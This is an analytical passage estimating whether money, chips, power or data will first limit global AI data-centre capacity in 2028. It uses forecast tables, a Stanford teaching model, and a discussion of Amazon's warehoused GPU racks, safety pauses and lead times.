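Rising spending on tasks could mean either that developers are buying more of them or that the experts who write them are scarce. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so data would take up a growing share of its budget if data costs rose faster than that. If the money bought many more useful tasks, data would be expensive but not scarce. If developers paid four times as much for about the same number of tasks, they would be bidding against each other for a small group of experts.

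## Which of these variables change the answer

A shortage of text would mainly change how much compute developers want, so money, chips or power is likely to run short first. The three are easier to compare by how many gigawatts of AI capacity each would let the world add in 2028. The comparison is global because money and chips cross borders easily.

### A table for 2028

The table below is this reference's own arithmetic, based on published forecasts.

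The low figure for money comes from Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, which reports that many Wall Street estimates put hyperscalers' 2027 capital expenditure above $850 billion. If investors allowed no increase in 2028 and hyperscalers spent everything on AI, $850 billion would buy 17 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt.

The high figure starts from Epoch AI's projection of more than $1 trillion in spending for 2027, about 40% above the $716 billion Creative Strategies gives for 2026. Another 40% rise would bring spending to $1.4 trillion in 2028. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, could spend another $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027. Adding $300 billion to the 2028 figure gives $1.7 trillion, which buys 45 GW at Michael and Cottier's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. That cost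 may be too high, since Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site at $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt.

N3 output in 2027 should be enough for chips that need 17 to 28 GW. If the lower figure grew 9%, the top of TSMC's historical range, it would reach 19 GW in 2028. The high estimate for 2028, 50 GW, assumes that new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while computation per watt improves 1.4-fold, so the power that new chips need grows 1.79-fold from 28 GW.

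Chip sales give a similar result. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were new. Epoch AI estimated that 15 million need over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, the new chips of 2025 needed about 9 GW, and three years of 1.79-fold growth would raise that to 51 GW. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both calculations use the same growth rate and "over 10 GW" is a minimum.

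For power, the low figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The IEA expects 75% of that to be for AI, which is 90 GW over four years, or about 23 GW a year. The high figure starts from the 50 GW of data centres that Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2027. If this grew 41% in 2028, the average rate in SemiAnalysis's American forecast, the world would add 71 GW. With the same 75% share, 53 GW of that would be for AI.

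| Input | Low | Central | High | Source of low figure | Source of high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 17 GW | 28 GW | 45 GW | Creative Strategies | Epoch AI, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Chips | 19 GW | 31 GW | 50 GW | Chiam and colleagues, with TSMC's past growth | Chiam and colleagues, with Epoch AI's growth rate |
| Power | 23 GW | 35 GW | 53 GW | IEA, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Ontiveros and colleagues |

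Each central figure is the geometric mean of the low and high figures, so the ratio of the central figure to the low one equals the ratio of the high figure to the central one.

In the central case, money limits scaling first, but its limit is only 3 GW below the one set by chips, and the likely errors are much larger than that. Some sources count only the power used by computers while others count whole facilities, which alone can make a difference of 30%. The figures for money are also probably too low, because they are based on what companies are expected to spend, given the chips and sites they can get, rather than the most they could raise. The IEA's forecast has a similar problem, because it already allows for shortages of packaging and memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

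### Moving one variable at a time

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the central case alone.

| Change | Money | Chips | Power | First constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 GW | 31 GW | 35 GW | Money |
| Low money | 17 GW | 31 GW | 35 GW | Money |
| High money | 45 GW | 31 GW | 35 GW | Chips |
| Low chips | 28 GW | 19 GW | 35 GW | Chips |
| High chips | 28 GW | 50 GW | 35 GW | Money |
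| Low power | 28 GW | 31 GW | 23 GW | Power |
| High power | 28 GW | 31 GW | 53 GW | Money |
| On-site plants add 15 GW less | 28 GW | 31 GW | 24 GW | Power |
| Efficiency grows 1.28-fold a year, not 1.4-fold | 31 GW | 37 GW | 35 GW | Money |

Changing the estimate for money, chips or power can change which constraint comes first. In the central case, money runs out first, at 28 GW, so raising the estimates for chips or power doesn't change the answer. If the estimate for money is raised enough, chips become the first constraint, with a limit only 4 GW below that for power.

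The amount of on-site power built by 2028 changes the answer under some forecasts but not others. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that Tim Hade of Voltus, a company that helps electricity users earn money by being flexible, thinks SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 GW of on-site power by 2028 is a fantasy. Suppose on-site plants add 6 GW in 2028 instead of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis's forecast requires. If three-quarters of the missing 15 GW would have gone to AI, AI capacity would be 11 GW lower. That would make power the first constraint in the central case, although the central figure may already allow for some of the loss. SemiAnalysis's own figure would fall from 53 GW to 42 GW, which is still more than the available chips could use.

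The grid is unlikely to make up the difference that year. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* forecasts 55 to 65 GW of new gas plants on the American grid between 2025 and 2030, with the power shortage most severe through 2028 and 2029.

The last row of the table assumes that computation per watt improves more slowly for two years. Each chip would need 20% more power for the same work, so the same factories would produce enough chips to use 37 GW. The same money would also buy more gigawatts, but less than 20% more, because about a third of the cost is for buildings and other facilities. Money would still be the first limit, but power would now limit scaling before chips do. Shorter number formats would not change these figures, because the same chips would do more work on the same power.

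Power also matters more in the United States than in the world as a whole. If the country gets 75% of the world's new chips and AI investment, it has chips for 23 GW and money for 21 GW. The low case for power is 15 GW from the grid plus 6 GW generated on site, and the high case is the 42 GW implied by SemiAnalysis's forecast. If three-quarters of the power goes to AI, the central figure is 22 GW. Chips, money and power are therefore nearly tied, and the low case is generous because other customers also need the grid's new capacity.

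### Why data has no row

Data limits the demand for training compute, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this limit could arrive early. If sparse models learn best from 240 tokens per parameter, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held only about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including its low-quality text.

But final training runs use only part of a developer's compute. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2024 and 2025, final runs use less than a quarter of it. If developers wanted 40 GW of new capacity in 2028 and a lack of data made all final runs pointless, they would still want more than 30 GW, but the central case has money for only 28 GW.

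So a data shortage wouldn't change the first constraint in the central case, unless it also put off investors.

### A model that assumes its answer

An interactive teaching model from Stanford shows how easily assumed growth rates can determine the answer. Users set each input's yearly growth with sliders, and the model labels the slowest-growing input the bottleneck. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, so energy is the bottleneck.

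| Slider settings, with the others at their defaults | Bottleneck |
|---|---|
| All defaults | Energy |
| Chips at 80% | Energy |
| Energy at 30% | Memory bandwidth |
| Energy, memory and networks at 50% | Chips |
| Chips at 10% | Chips |

Stanford suggests raising chip production to 80% to watch the bottleneck shift to energy, but energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings.

The model also compares growth in chips' computing power with growth in electrical power. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, 15% more electricity supports 61% more computation. That is faster than the default growth of chips, so chips would run short before energy. But Epoch AI's newer estimate is that chip sales are rising 150% a year (2.5-fold), in which case energy would again run short first.

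Growth rates alone can't show which input is short today, because a slow-growing input may start with plenty to spare. If a country had twice the energy its chips needed, and both grew at the model's default rates, energy wouldn't become the limiting input for about three years. Stanford calls the model a teaching toy and acknowledges that it treats the inputs as independent.

### How one shortage affects another

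A developer with more revenue can buy more power and more chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that renting 1 GW of Nvidia's GB300 systems normally costs about $12 billion a year. They expect SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion for capacity it can deliver in three to five months. A customer paying those prices spends at least $18 billion extra per year to avoid waiting, far more than the $5 billion cost of an on-site power plant. Few customers could afford this if they earned only the industry's average revenue per gigawatt, so the premium depends on a few developers earning much more.

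Money also helps chip factories expand, though more slowly. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories cost little compared with what customers already spend on AI hardware, so Nvidia could afford to subsidise new ones. Prepayments in 2027 would come too late to add much to chip supply in 2028.

A shortage of chips can hide a shortage of power. In the table's low case for both, there are enough chips to use 19 GW and 23 GW of power available, so every chip has power. If new factories raised the supply of chips to 31 GW, the industry would be 8 GW short of power. A forecaster who had warned about power would have looked wrong until the factories opened.

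A revenue shortfall relieves the shortages of both chips and power. If there were only enough money for 17 GW, its low figure, while chips and power stayed at their central figures, the industry would have 14 GW of chips and 18 GW of power to spare. People might conclude that the shortages had never been real, even if factories and power companies had expanded as slowly as forecasters expected.

Such a reversal could happen quickly because some contracts are easy to leave. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google let the customer cancel with 90 days' notice. Even at $50 billion a year, 90 days of rent is only about $12 billion, a quarter of the cost of building the capacity. Nvidia may also finance part of SpaceX's purchases, so weak chip sales could reduce the money available to buyers as well as the money paid to suppliers.

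More supply can in turn make money scarcer. Ontiveros and colleagues expect interest rates to rise sharply as developers borrow to pay for the sites due in 2027. Cheaper compute could also bring in more revenue, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### What Amazon's idle chips show

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was storing new Nvidia systems in warehouses. Internal emails showed that its cloud division expected $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion each month afterwards. Some sites had room for the racks but not enough electricity, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). If equipment makes up two-thirds of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, $3 billion a month would equip about 1.1 GW a year. But IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that the emails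 don't show that all of the equipment is idle, and Amazon says that storing hardware near its destination is good practice.

The obvious explanation is that Amazon is short of power. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues instead that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that take years to install the chips. He estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips are in storage or without power. By the same conversion, those chips amount to 6 to 9 GW, or between a third and three-quarters of the AI chips that N3 factories could supply in 2026.

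Zitron's evidence includes a Bloomberg report that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of capacity is for AI chips. This shows that announced capacity is a poor guide to AI compute, but it doesn't show how many chips Microsoft has in storage.

Rental prices help to separate the two explanations. A B200 cost $6.01 an hour on the spot market in October, about 40% more than in January, according to 龙玥's *媒体爆料* (2026). If companies had bought chips that nobody needed, chips already running should have become cheaper to rent. Speculation may still explain some purchases, but demand for working chips was clearly strong.

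High chip rents can't show whether power or chips are the constraint, because a shortage of either makes working chips scarce. Amazon used to pay for racks once they were installed, but now takes ownership before its sites are ready, reportedly so that competitors can't get the racks first. It is acting as if chips are scarce, even though its immediate problem is power.

The resale price of new racks without a site would help distinguish between these explanations. If power were short across the industry, many owners would have racks they couldn't use and would sell them at a discount. If chips were short, companies with spare power would pay full price or more. It would also help to know why each rack was waiting, because more power stations wouldn't fix some of the reported causes. Amazon's head of AI infrastructure told staff that plumbers and electricians were scarce in west Texas, and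 Singh (2026), in *Explained*, lists unfinished buildings and poor system design among the causes of idle chips.

### Pauses for safety

Scaling could also slow for reasons other than money, chips, power and data. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for safety reasons, and Amodei called for slower development.

The pauses seem to have reduced the use of compute without slowing growth in its supply. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic's compute spending and Broadcom's TPU shipments both kept growing fast in the third quarter, when Anthropic paused some training. This evidence is limited because customers generally keep paying for reserved chips they don't use, and Broadcom's customers had ordered those TPUs before the pauses.

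A short pause also wastes little compute. If a developer that used half its compute for research and training stopped all of that work for a month, it would lose about 4% of its compute for the year. It would still have the same chips and could use some of them to serve customers.

A longer pause could reduce growth by delaying new models and their expected revenue. Developers might then cancel contracts with short notice periods, and investors might hesitate to finance new sites. Like a data shortage, an agreement to slow training would reduce the compute developers want for final runs, though they could still use more for inference. Amodei's call has not yet had that effect at his own company, which by November had committed to $895 billion of computing.

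### Slower growth without a shortage

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that compute growth could slow even without a shortage of any input. A lead time is the time between planning a project and using the result. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

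Longer lead times matter because investors don't know how much a larger cluster will earn. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund smaller steps and check the returns before each one. A developer growing a thousandfold in three tenfold steps would need three years if each step took a year. If the steps took one, two and three years, it would need six, and growth during the last step would be only about 2.2-fold a year. This slowdown could happen even if the developer never had trouble buying chips or power for the step it was on.

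Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's growth rate at the time, 2.2-fold a year, would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The delay is uncertain, because Epoch AI also thinks that each tenfold increase might add only four months and that companies could shorten lead times by spending more or applying for permits before they have funding.

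Events since then have mostly gone against the forecast. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, faster than when Epoch AI wrote the essay. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to pass 1,500 MW in late 2029 or 2030, but it is now due to reach 1,632 MW in early 2028. SpaceX's newest building near Memphis was on course for 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up.

Investors have also been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Companies had signed almost $1 trillion of non-cancellable data-centre leases in 2026 by October, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. But SpaceX's 90-day terms let customers commit in small steps, as Epoch AI predicted, while SpaceX takes the risk.

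The argument may still apply to 2028 and later, when growth depends more on new chip factories. If investors waited for returns from one expansion before paying for the next, spending might cover only about 17 GW, the table's low figure, even if lenders had money available. This would look like a shortage of capital, but lower interest rates would do little to increase spending.
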